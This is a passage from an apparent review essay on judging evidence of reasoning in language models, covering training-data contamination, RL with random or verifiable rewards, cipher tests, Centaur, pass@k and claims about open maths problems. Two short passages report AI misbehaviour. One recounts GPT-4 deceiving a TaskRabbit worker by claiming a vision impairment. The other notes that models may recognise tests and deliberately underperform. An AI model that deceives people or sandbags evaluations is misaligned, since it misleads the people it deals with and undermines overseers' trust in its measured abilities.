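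The most direct challenge comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used synthetic arithmetic problems and saved copies of OLMo 2 from different points in its training. Copies from early in pretraining barely improved even when rewarded for correct answers, but copies from a later stage, when the developers had added selected, task-focused data, sometimes improved a great deal when rewarded at random. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the text of every training question with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best run still went from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 per cent. Since the text of the training questions had been replaced, the model could not have been recalling answers to them.

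The best runs make the effect look larger than it usually is. When Mao and colleagues trained one copy 16 times on the same stored answers with random rewards, its best score was 80 per cent, up from 13.5, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Picking the best of 16 runs also requires an answer key, which brings back some of the information the random rewards left out. Still, a model with no relevant ability could hardly reach 80 per cent by luck. The ability may have come from the task-focused data, which would mean the model had practised this kind of problem but had not seen these particular ones.

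*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and leaves the question open, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It reports that the original gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, and unused ability and formatting explain some of the other gains.

The teacher doesn't need to wait for this dispute to end, because the finding that Qwen2.5 had trained on MATH-500 doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose the chance of a duplicate is 0.55, about the share of questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete. With the same success rates as in the example of the popular problem, the likelihood ratio for a correct answer to a MATH-500 question is about 1.7, which should raise a probability of 50 per cent to only about 62 per cent.

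### What developers disclose

With closed models, outsiders cannot run the searches that exposed the duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Spiesberger and colleagues stress that they could find the problem only because Olmo 3's developers were so open, and they expect larger closed corpora to contain more duplicates. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. In the official template, developers are asked to name large public datasets, list the web domains from which they took the most text, and describe their use of customers' data and synthetic data. The teacher could learn from such a summary that a developer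 had collected text from a certain mathematics forum, but not whether a particular thread was included or whether a synthetic dataset contained rewritten versions of a benchmark.

Few companies volunteer much about their training data. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they make public, gave an average of 40, down from 58 the year before. Training data was one of the subjects on which companies were least open. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, while IBM scored 95, which suggests that disclosure is possible despite commercial secrecy.

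To judge a claim about a model's reasoning, it helps to know when data collection ended for both pretraining and post-training, which benchmarks the developer searched for, whether it searched by wording or by meaning, and how many duplicates it found. These details are more useful than a list of sources. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers publish the number of duplicates, which a company could do without releasing any of the data. With this information, outsiders would still have to trust the search, but they would know what it could have missed.

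### The objection that people also learn from examples

If a model learned to calculate slopes from textbooks and code, as Ruis and colleagues suggest, it learned much as a student does. Anyone who dismissed its answers only because it learned this way would be applying a double standard, as Gilestro charges.

Nwadike and colleagues use the term *task contamination* for cases where a model's training data includes the practice examples that come with a benchmark, much as a student might be given past papers. In test-data contamination, the training data includes the test items themselves, as if the student had been given the exam. Working through past papers isn't wrong, but the student's success in the exam is then weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar problem than if they had only been taught the method.

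The number of similar examples in the training data also matters. At the rate that Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for MBPP, a million training examples would include about 400 versions of the exercise on flattening a list. If a student had done the exercise 400 times before an exam, the examiner would learn that the student could flatten lists, but almost nothing about whether the student could have found the method without that practice.

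Spiesberger and colleagues consider a more practical form of the objection. Developers may no longer be aiming for models that can handle entirely new tasks, and may prefer to include every common task in the training data. Users could then get reliable results even if most of the generalisation were shallow. The researchers accept this, but ask developers to say openly that their tests are no longer separate from their training data. They also doubt that filling in between familiar examples is always as good as handling unfamiliar ones.

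How worrying semantic duplicates are therefore depends on the claim. A programmer who needs lists flattened should be reassured to learn that the model has seen hundreds of examples, because this makes it more likely to flatten the next list correctly. The process claim may also still hold, as it did for the student who had drilled the two-case method. Semantic duplicates most weaken the claim that the model can find a method for itself. Testing that claim requires problems whose method, as well as wording, is missing from the training data.

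## Finding out how the model was trained

The same answer from two models that learned from the same text may count differently as evidence of reasoning if their developers rewarded different things. Pre-training rewards a base model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Developers can also train a model to match what people did in experiments, including their mistakes, or to reach answers that pass an automatic check. If training directly rewards a kind of output, the model is likely to produce it, whatever process it uses to do so.

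### Models that only predict text

Suppose the teacher gives the letters problem to a base model and it prints 640 instead of 821. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* that we can't assume the model was attempting the problem. Its training favoured likely continuations over correct ones, and the two can differ even in good textbooks. In an OLMo model's training data, they found passages that deliberately present mistaken reasoning, including one that illustrates a common error about supply and demand. A base model might likewise continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is wrong, but a program that marks only the letter would record a reasoning error.

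Chan and colleagues' case study relies on two operations that other researchers have found inside language models. One picks out the name that a passage has not yet repeated. If John and Mary go to a shop and John hands a bottle to somebody, it supplies "Mary". The other copies whatever followed a word the last time it appeared, so if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier, "Harry" leads to "Potter" again. Chan and colleagues imagine a model with only these two operations. Given two premises and the word "Therefore", it prints the name that has appeared only once, then copies the words that followed that name.

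| First premise | Second premise | Copied conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner | Ann had lunch | Sam made dinner | Yes |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner | Ann did not have lunch | Sam made dinner | Yes |
| Ann had lunch and Sam made dinner | Ann had lunch | Sam made dinner | Yes |
| Ann had lunch if and only if Sam made dinner | Ann had lunch | Sam made dinner | Yes |
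| If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner | Sam made dinner | Ann had lunch | No |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner | Sam made dinner | Ann had lunch | No |

The model does not check whether an argument is valid. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the first four results alone that it uses logic, or from the last two alone that it reasons but is prone to fallacies.

To see whether real models behave like this, Chan and colleagues wrote 7,600 valid prompts on the pattern of the first row and 7,600 invalid ones on the pattern of the fifth. They ran the prompts on 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the models answered most prompts of both kinds with the copied conclusion. A few did so less often for the invalid prompts, but they tended to print garbled copies instead, such as "Ann had dinner", and hadn't detected the fallacy.

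The experiment supports the claim that these outputs are not attempts at logic, but it doesn't show that the models are incapable of logic. Anyone who writes the premises in the fifth row and then "Therefore" is probably about to commit the fallacy or give an example of it, so even a perfect logician would guess "Ann had lunch" if asked to predict the next words. The researchers also didn't look inside the 13 models to check that copying produced the conclusions, or try the prompts on post-trained models, which might have made the same mistakes.

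Chan and colleagues list 23 earlier studies as representative of the field. All of them tested base models, and 12 tested only base models. Those 12 include all five studies that looked for the internal circuits behind reasoning. The claims most open to doubt are those that use a base model's wrong answers to infer that language models in general have some bias or inability. The circuit studies may still describe their base models correctly, but someone still has to check whether the same circuits operate after post-training.

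Successes that copying cannot explain are much less affected. The number 821, for example, appears nowhere in the letters problem. If a base model regularly solved new problems of that kind, this would be good evidence that it could derive answers, whatever it was trained to do. Chan and colleagues call such success "purely incidental" to the training objective, but the model would still have the ability. They accept that base models' scores help developers forecast how well the models will do after post-training, and that researchers could remove the doubt about what a base model was doing by steering it towards following instructions.

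### Ciphers and probable answers

Researchers can also use the training objective to predict which mistakes a model will make. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) draw a comparison with birds. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. Similarly, a system that developed to predict text should have habits that suit prediction, and some of them should persist when people use it for something else. In particular, it should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

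In a shift cipher, the sender replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and the reader counts back. The procedure is the same for a sensible sentence as for a jumble of words. But GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13 per cent when it was an improbable one.

How common the task was also mattered. Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it appears online over 100 times more often than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made a mistake when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31. GPT-4 had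 been through post-training, so these effects are not confined to base models.

#### Adding written reasoning

These tests mostly asked for the answer straight away. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode single words one letter at a time. They tested all 25 shifts and words at five levels of probability, from "mariner" down to strings like "xcbrouw".

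The design distinguishes between several ways the model could get an answer. If it followed the procedure perfectly, it would always succeed. If it relied on memory, it would do best on commonly used shifts. If it sometimes made mistakes at individual steps, its accuracy would fall as the number of steps grew. If it favoured probable text, it would do better on real words.

GPT-4's results showed the last three patterns together. Its accuracy ranged from 26 to 70 per cent depending on how probable the answer was. Accuracy fell as the shift grew towards 12, then recovered at the highest shifts, because going back 25 places is the same as going forward one. It also jumped at 13, the most familiar shift, even though 13 takes the most steps. GPT-4 was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could carry out the procedure, and many of its failures with letters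 were failures of performance.

GPT-4's final answer did not always match the letters it had just worked out. If the steps spelled S, T, A, Z, a model that favors probable words might answer "STAY". With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got the steps wrong but the final answer right for 55 of 100 common words and only 19 of 100 nonsense strings.

A later model made a similar mistake. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. The right answer is "rakibo zlmqwe", but GPT-4o wrote "ranker zlmqwe". It decoded the second string correctly but turned the first into an English word. The paper describes this as a correct chain of reasoning with an incorrect answer, although the chain only stated the method. A preference for probable text would explain why GPT-4o wrote an English word.

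#### Reasoning models

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems, so it was an obvious next test. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the preview version of o1 did much better than earlier models, but its performance still depended on probability. Its accuracy on shift ciphers rose from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable, and it used more tokens when the answer was improbable.

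The popularity of a task now made much less difference. The preview version scored 100 per cent when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent when using the second letters. The gap came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", the preview version was clearly better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse.

Models have improved a lot since 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about the best current ones, but the method is still useful. A tester can keep the procedure the same, vary how probable the answer is, and compare the scores, or compare the number of tokens the model uses if every answer is right. *CipherBank* (2025) tested later models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and found that they often got names wrong in two of its ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so this could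 be the same effect, but the study did not vary probability separately.

A model whose answers depend on how probable they are may still be deriving them. People who decoded "STAZ" would suspect a mistake and might well change it to "STAY". But because of this dependence, a correct answer is stronger evidence that the model derived it when the answer would have been hard to guess.

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) proposes a middle position that fits these results, in which the prompt directs a model to relevant patterns from its training and the model extends them to the case at hand. Base models need examples in the prompt to do this, while instruction-tuned models can work from a description of the task. But "extending a pattern" could describe almost any success, so the account needs a limit, stated in advance, on how far a model can extend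 what it has learned. The paper does call for tests that separate basic extrapolation from wider generalisation.

### Models trained on human choices

Some models learn to behave like participants in psychology experiments. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) present what they call a foundation model of human cognition. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. The resulting model predicted people's choices better than models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. It could still predict choices when the researchers changed a task's cover story.

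In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) writes that Centaur's developers originally claimed it was the first true unified model of human cognition. They softened this claim in the version Nature published in 2025, where the phrase appears only in the conclusion and isn't clearly defined. Pirolli thinks that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour that leaves out cognition.

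*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) accuses Centaur's supporters of the "ascription fallacy", which is inferring from a system's human-like performance that it has human-like mechanisms, and then explaining its outputs with theories of the human mind. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so a close match is probable whether or not it works as people do. The likelihood ratio is therefore low, and the match is weak evidence that Centaur works as people do.

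Centaur is less certain about the choices that people take longer to make. This doesn't show that it tracks their thinking, either. People generally take longer when a choice is uncertain, so any model that predicts the choices well should show the same pattern.

#### The two-step task

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that systems without Centaur's training could match it, using a well-known game called the two-step task. A player chooses one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to the other. The player then trades with one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure, and each alien's chance of doing so changes slowly. People mix two strategies in this game. One is to repeat what worked, so a player who finds treasure takes the same ship again. The other is to think about the routes, so a player who finds treasure after the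 ship flew to its less usual planet switches to the ship that normally flies there.

The researchers did not train the five general-purpose models on human choices, but gave them a document about the rewards that a retrieval tool could search. The score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a system gave to the choice a person made. Lower scores are better, and a system that always gave a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69.

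| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the document | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the document | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the document | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the document | 0.58 |
| Psychologists' model of the task | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 without Centaur's training | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick without current rewards | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1 without current rewards | 0.69 |

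Da Pelo and colleagues describe the first five systems below Centaur as comparable to it. This is generous, because four of them were significantly worse on an approximate statistical test. The fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, was not significantly worse (p ≈ 0.095), but that doesn't show that it performed as well as Centaur.

The bigger problem is that the document listed which aliens would give rewards on the current turn, which no human player could know. When the researchers removed this information and retested two of the systems, both fell almost to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Centaur's success is easy to reproduce using only what the players knew. It still supports the argument about mechanisms, because systems that could look up the rewards came fairly close to Centaur's score by a method no person could have used.

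Their evidence about the brain has a similar difficulty. Binz and colleagues reported that training made Centaur's internal activity a better predictor of brain scans. Da Pelo and colleagues had general-purpose models write out predicted brain activity, which correlated with real scans at up to 0.93 on average. But they had shown the models a sample pattern, and they accept that this figure is not comparable with Centaur's correlation of about 0.37.

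Finally, they scored Centaur against four features that theories of human learning associate with the task. It had one, since it keeps earlier turns available. It lacked a human-sized limit on memory, its parameters did not change after each reward, and it had no explicit mechanism for combining the flight probabilities with the value of each planet. They based the last judgement on Centaur's general design, but a network might well represent the flight probabilities without a separate component for them. The score is a reason to doubt that Centaur works as people do, though someone would have to look inside it to settle the matter.

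### Models rewarded for correct answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers largely removes the worry that a model isn't trying to be right. But it might either teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or make it more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1 per cent and k is 256, this is 92 per cent. A base model that seems unable to solve a problem may therefore only be unlikely to solve it on the first try.

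They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved fewer problems than before training. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. Given enough attempts at the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

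They conclude that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. But the distilled model they tested, which was trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, beat its base model however many attempts both were given.

The base models might have reached the right answers by luck, since someone guessing at random among the thousand possible AIME answers would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had seven such problems on the AIME. They set one aside as unclear and found at least one valid solution for five of the other six. On a set of primary-school problems, they found at least one for 24 out of 25. The samples are small, but luck doesn't seem to explain most of the successes. A valid solution to an AIME problem is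 also well beyond the copying that Chan and colleagues described.

The narrowing did not occur with every training algorithm. Yue and colleagues compared six on the same 821 problems, and models trained with three of them matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts per problem. The researchers left open whether much more training would eventually let a model surpass its base model.

#### The reply from overtraining

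In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept the measurements but not the conclusion. During training, a model typically makes about eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, and at that rate at least one success in 256 attempts is practically certain. More training on that problem cannot improve the 256-attempt score. It can only make the model favour some solutions over others, which may reduce its success on other problems. The total score could therefore fall even when training has produced real gains.

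The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the average single-attempt score on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2 to 70.6. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the 256-attempt score rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

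They then designed a method that concentrates training on such problems. On the 2025 AIME, it raised the 256-attempt score from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On two other difficult benchmarks, it only matched the base model.

A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its chance of success on each attempt is 1 in 1,000, it will fail 256 times in a row 77 per cent of the time. When every attempt fails, this training has no correct solution to reward. It makes the wrong solutions less probable, which raises the total probability of everything else the model might write. Whether the result counts as new reasoning depends partly on how "new reasoning" is defined.

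Other papers disagree on this question. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view. A curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems, could plausibly help. One common algorithm compares each attempt at a problem with the average of its group, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. Training on easier problems first could help the model occasionally solve the harder ones, which would then give it something to learn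 from.

#### What the dispute changes

Training that only makes existing solutions more frequent can still greatly improve a model's performance on long problems. Suppose a solution has 30 steps and a base model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 800 attempts. If training raises the figure for each step to 98 per cent, the model will succeed more than half the time. With 100 steps, the chance of success rises from about 2 in 10 billion to 13 per cent. The base model could in principle have produced the longer solution too, but it would have needed too many attempts to be practical.

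Both sides think that trained models often reach answers through valid working, so the dispute has little bearing on whether a model derived a particular answer. It matters more for explaining where the ability came from and for interpreting a base model's low score. Qwen2.5-7B's score of 10.2 per cent, for example, was a poor guide to its competence. Part of the later improvement may not have been in reasoning. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples and often got badly formatted or nonsensical replies, and Chen and colleagues attribute some of the early gains from training to better presentation of answers. Recall can also contribute, as the experiments with random rewards on Qwen suggested.

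These experiments used fairly small models and short training runs, so they don't establish a limit on what the largest systems can learn. Finding out whether reinforcement learning gave OpenAI's model the ability to solve the unit distance problem would require running its base model on the problem a great many times.

### What developers say about training

Outsiders can rarely make that comparison with a commercial model. Yue and colleagues could because Alibaba had released its Qwen base models. When McCoy and colleagues tested o1, they found nothing in OpenAI's description about how much the model had been trained on next-word prediction, and they had to infer that it was a good deal. They could see how many tokens o1 used in its reasoning but not the reasoning itself.

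A gap like this can carry over to any model built on another. Centaur was built on Llama 3.1, and Da Pelo and colleagues point out that Meta has not disclosed exactly what Llama 3.1 was trained on. Its training data may have included writing about brain-imaging research, and some of Centaur's apparent insight into the brain could have come from there.

A claim about a model's reasoning is easier to judge if readers know whether the reward in reinforcement learning depended on the final answer, the steps or people's opinions of the response, and whether it covered the written reasoning. A general statement that the company used reinforcement learning is not much help. It also matters whether the developer trained the model on another model's solutions. DeepSeek disclosed this in the name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but if a developer doesn't disclose distillation, readers may credit a model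 with discovering a method that it was shown in training.

The most useful thing a developer can release is a copy of the model from each stage of training. The teacher could then give the letters problem to the base model 256 times, read the attempts that reach 821, and do the same with each later version.

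## Finding out how the output was produced

A teacher who knew everything about a model's training could still misjudge an answer without knowing the setting in which the model produced it. The table shows how each part of the setting could explain a correct answer to the letters problem.

| What to find out | How it could explain the answer 821 |
|---|---|
| Prompts and hints | Somebody suggested treating "G comes first" and "G comes second" as separate cases |
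| Tools and search | The model found the published solution, or ran a program that counted the pairings |
| Checkers | Software rejected wrong answers until 821 came up |
| Number of attempts | The model answered 200 times and was right four times |
| Selection | Somebody who knew the answer chose which attempt to show |
| Human steering | Somebody noticed a mistake in the first count and asked the model to look again |
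| Signs of a test | The model recognised an AIME problem, so it knew that the answer was a whole number from 0 to 999 |

Whoever runs the model can record most of how an output was produced by logging every prompt, tool call and attempt. It is harder to find out whether the model recognised that it was being tested. The International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Recognising a test can't make an invalid proof valid. But it might lead a model to take more care than usual or deliberately do badly, so its score would be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use. Testers can reduce this problem by wording test questions like everyday requests.

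### Hints from the questioner

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans was famous for doing arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission of experts found no trickery, and von Osten was apparently honest. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans under different conditions. Hans did well when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and badly when the questioner didn't know it or was out of sight. Pfungst noticed that questioners relaxed very slightly when Hans reached the right number of taps, and that Hans stopped when he saw this.

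Someone questioning a model can make the same mistake. Suppose the model could give either of two answers, and the questioner asks "Are you sure?" only when it gives the wrong one. If the model switches whenever it is asked this, it will always end up with the right answer, but only because the questioner chose it. Pfungst's remedy still works. Somebody who doesn't know the answer can run the conversation, or the questioner can write all the messages beforehand.

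A famous case from 2023 involved more deliberate help. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. According to a fuller account of the test, a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and a person had to carry out the model's instructions on the web because it couldn't use a browser. Many people took OpenAI's report to mean that the model had thought of the whole scheme, but Melanie Mitchell went through the fuller account and argued that GPT-4 had received much more prompting than the report implied.

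Mitchell's criticism largely refutes the claim that GPT-4 planned the scheme by itself. It is less effective against the claim that GPT-4 could produce a suitable lie when a task required one, because GPT-4 seems to have come up with the excuse about eyesight on its own.

### How many attempts, and who chose

A system with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 98 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 200 independent attempts. Someone who saw only a successful attempt might wrongly think the system reliable.

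Trying many problems once each has much the same effect. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro has a 0.4 per cent chance of solving a minor open problem in mathematics in one attempt. At that rate, one attempt at each of 700 problems would have a 94 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

Both calculations assume that every problem is equally hard for the system. Rybin suspects that GPT-5.5 Pro can solve a few open problems and has little chance with the rest, though this needs more experiments. One attempt at each problem would give about the same score in both cases, but repeated attempts would give different scores. If the system has a 2 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, 200 attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. If it always solves 2 per cent of the problems and never solves the others, extra attempts would add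 nothing.

Choosing the best of many attempts can only find successes that the system has some chance of producing. Random guessing can hit an AIME answer given enough attempts, so unreported attempts can make guessing look like reasoning. But even billions of random guesses would not produce a valid ten-page proof. For long proofs, unreported attempts therefore seriously weaken a claim that the system is reliable, but they do much less to weaken the claim that it derived the result.

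It can also be hard to say what counts as one attempt. The structure of GPT-5.5 Pro is not public, but Rybin thinks it probably runs between 5 and 100 copies of the ordinary model in parallel and combines their ideas into the one answer the user sees. Even a single copy may try dozens of approaches in its written reasoning and abandon them. The total number of tokens is often a better measure of effort than the number of attempts.

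A good hint can replace a great many attempts. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by roughly

2ᵏ + t,

where k is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and t is the time the expert would then need. The term 2ᵏ is there because an expert without the hints could try every possible set of that length. By this measure, someone who gives a model ten well-chosen yes-or-no hints may save it about a thousand attempts. Gowers adds that a surprising hint should count for more than its length suggests. "Look for a counterexample" is only one bit, but it is worth a lot when everyone believes the conjecture.

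### What a checker adds

On average, 200 attempts with a 2 per cent success rate produce 4 right answers and 196 wrong ones, and a person or program has to tell them apart. If a checker accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, it will accept about 4 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so only 29 per cent of the accepted answers will be right. If it instead accepts only 0.1 per cent of the wrong ones, 95 per cent of the accepted answers will be right, even though the model is the same.

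Mathematicians have an unusually good checker in Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a small program can verify every step. Checking a proof in ordinary English is harder. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system in which one agent points out possible errors in a proof and another tests whether they are real. OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. In a number theory paper, it found an error that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had missed in 12 rounds of review.

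A checker can also help a model improve its next attempt. In Rethlas, another system that Liu describes, one agent writes a proof as a series of smaller results. A second agent, which hasn't seen the first one's reasoning, lists errors and gaps and suggests repairs. They repeat this process until the second agent finds nothing wrong.

### When the system deserves the credit

Engineers call the software around a model a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, which writes prompts, calls tools, tracks the state of the work and reruns the model until the task is done. Mitchell and the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati both told Quanta Magazine that this kind of ordinary software is one reason the best current systems work.

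Liu compares models used through their web interfaces with the same or closely related models in a specialised harness.

| Problem | Model through its web interface | Model in a specialised harness |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof | GPT-5.5 gave a correct proof in 44 minutes |
| A question about matroid polynomials | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did not finish | GPT-5.6 Sol found a counterexample in about 5 hours |
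| A new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture | GPT-6 Astra failed even with guidance from an expert | GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 20 hours without help |

These results suggest that the harness can determine whether a model succeeds. They don't show how often this happens, because Liu helped to develop the harnesses and selected the examples. The web interface is also a harness, with its own search and code tools, so the results compare harnesses with each other rather than with a bare model. A fairer experiment would use the same amount of computing for both setups and report every problem tried.

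Gilestro's strongest claims about intelligence are about whole systems with tools and memory, and very few are about base models. That is a sensible default, but asking what each part contributed often gives a more specific answer. If Lean rejects 149 proofs without feedback and accepts the next, Lean accounts for the system's reliability, but the argument came from the model. If a search tool found the decisive lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one), or a person suggested the decisive idea, part of the argument came from outside the model. The best test is to remove one part and run the system again.

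### New mathematics

A new proof of an open problem is the strongest evidence of reasoning that an output can provide, because there should be no existing solution for the model to reproduce, but someone has to confirm that there wasn't one.

#### Problems that were only listed as open

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs an online database of Erdős's problems, objected that his database labels a problem "open" only to mean that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, and the executive deleted the post.

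*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which OpenAI researchers helped write, gives a more careful account. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain there that an "open" label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and not found it. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the database's 1,105 problems had this label. GPT-5 also found partial results on ten further problems and a misprint in the statement of another. Finding forgotten papers that people had looked for and missed is useful, but it is not evidence that GPT-5 could have proved the results itself.

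*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which Gilestro cites as an example of proper checking, separated the two abilities. An automatic checker that works in ordinary language reduced the agent's output on 700 problems labelled open to 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians graded 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The checker had therefore let through more wrong proofs than right ones, much like the checker with the 5 per cent error rate.

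The researchers then searched the literature for each of the 13. They classified five as apparently new and eight as already solved in published work. The paper had listed six as new when it appeared on 29 January, but by 5 February the researchers had reclassified problem 935 as a rediscovery. Liu, writing in November, counts four new solutions. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

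*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 correct answers include solutions that were already in the literature, and that nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. So 13 out of 700 is not the agent's success rate at proving open problems. The counts do give a rough idea of how strong the evidence from a correct answer is before anyone searches the literature. Suppose a system that could only retrieve solutions would have found all eight of the published ones. The agent got 13, so the likelihood ratio for a correct answer is about 13/8, or 1.6. The ratio is much higher after a thorough search finds no earlier solution.

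Other lists of open problems have also included some that were already solved. Liu reports that Erdős problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026, turned out to be a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped one from an earlier version after its compilers found the answer in the literature.

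A model is more likely to have seen the answer to an ordinary test question in training if the question is famous, but the reverse is true of open problems. If someone had published a solution to a problem that hundreds of specialists cared about, one of them would almost certainly have noticed. Unpublished work is harder to rule out. Liu reports that when OpenAI released its model Astra's solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work.

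Mathematicians can avoid much of this uncertainty by using problems they have just solved. In February 2026, eleven of them released ten lemmas from their current research under the name First Proof. According to Liu, experts judged that an internal OpenAI model had proved about five, and a majority of assessors accepted six proofs from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent. Because the organisers had fixed the list beforehand, everyone could see how many problems each system had failed to solve.

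#### The unit distance problem

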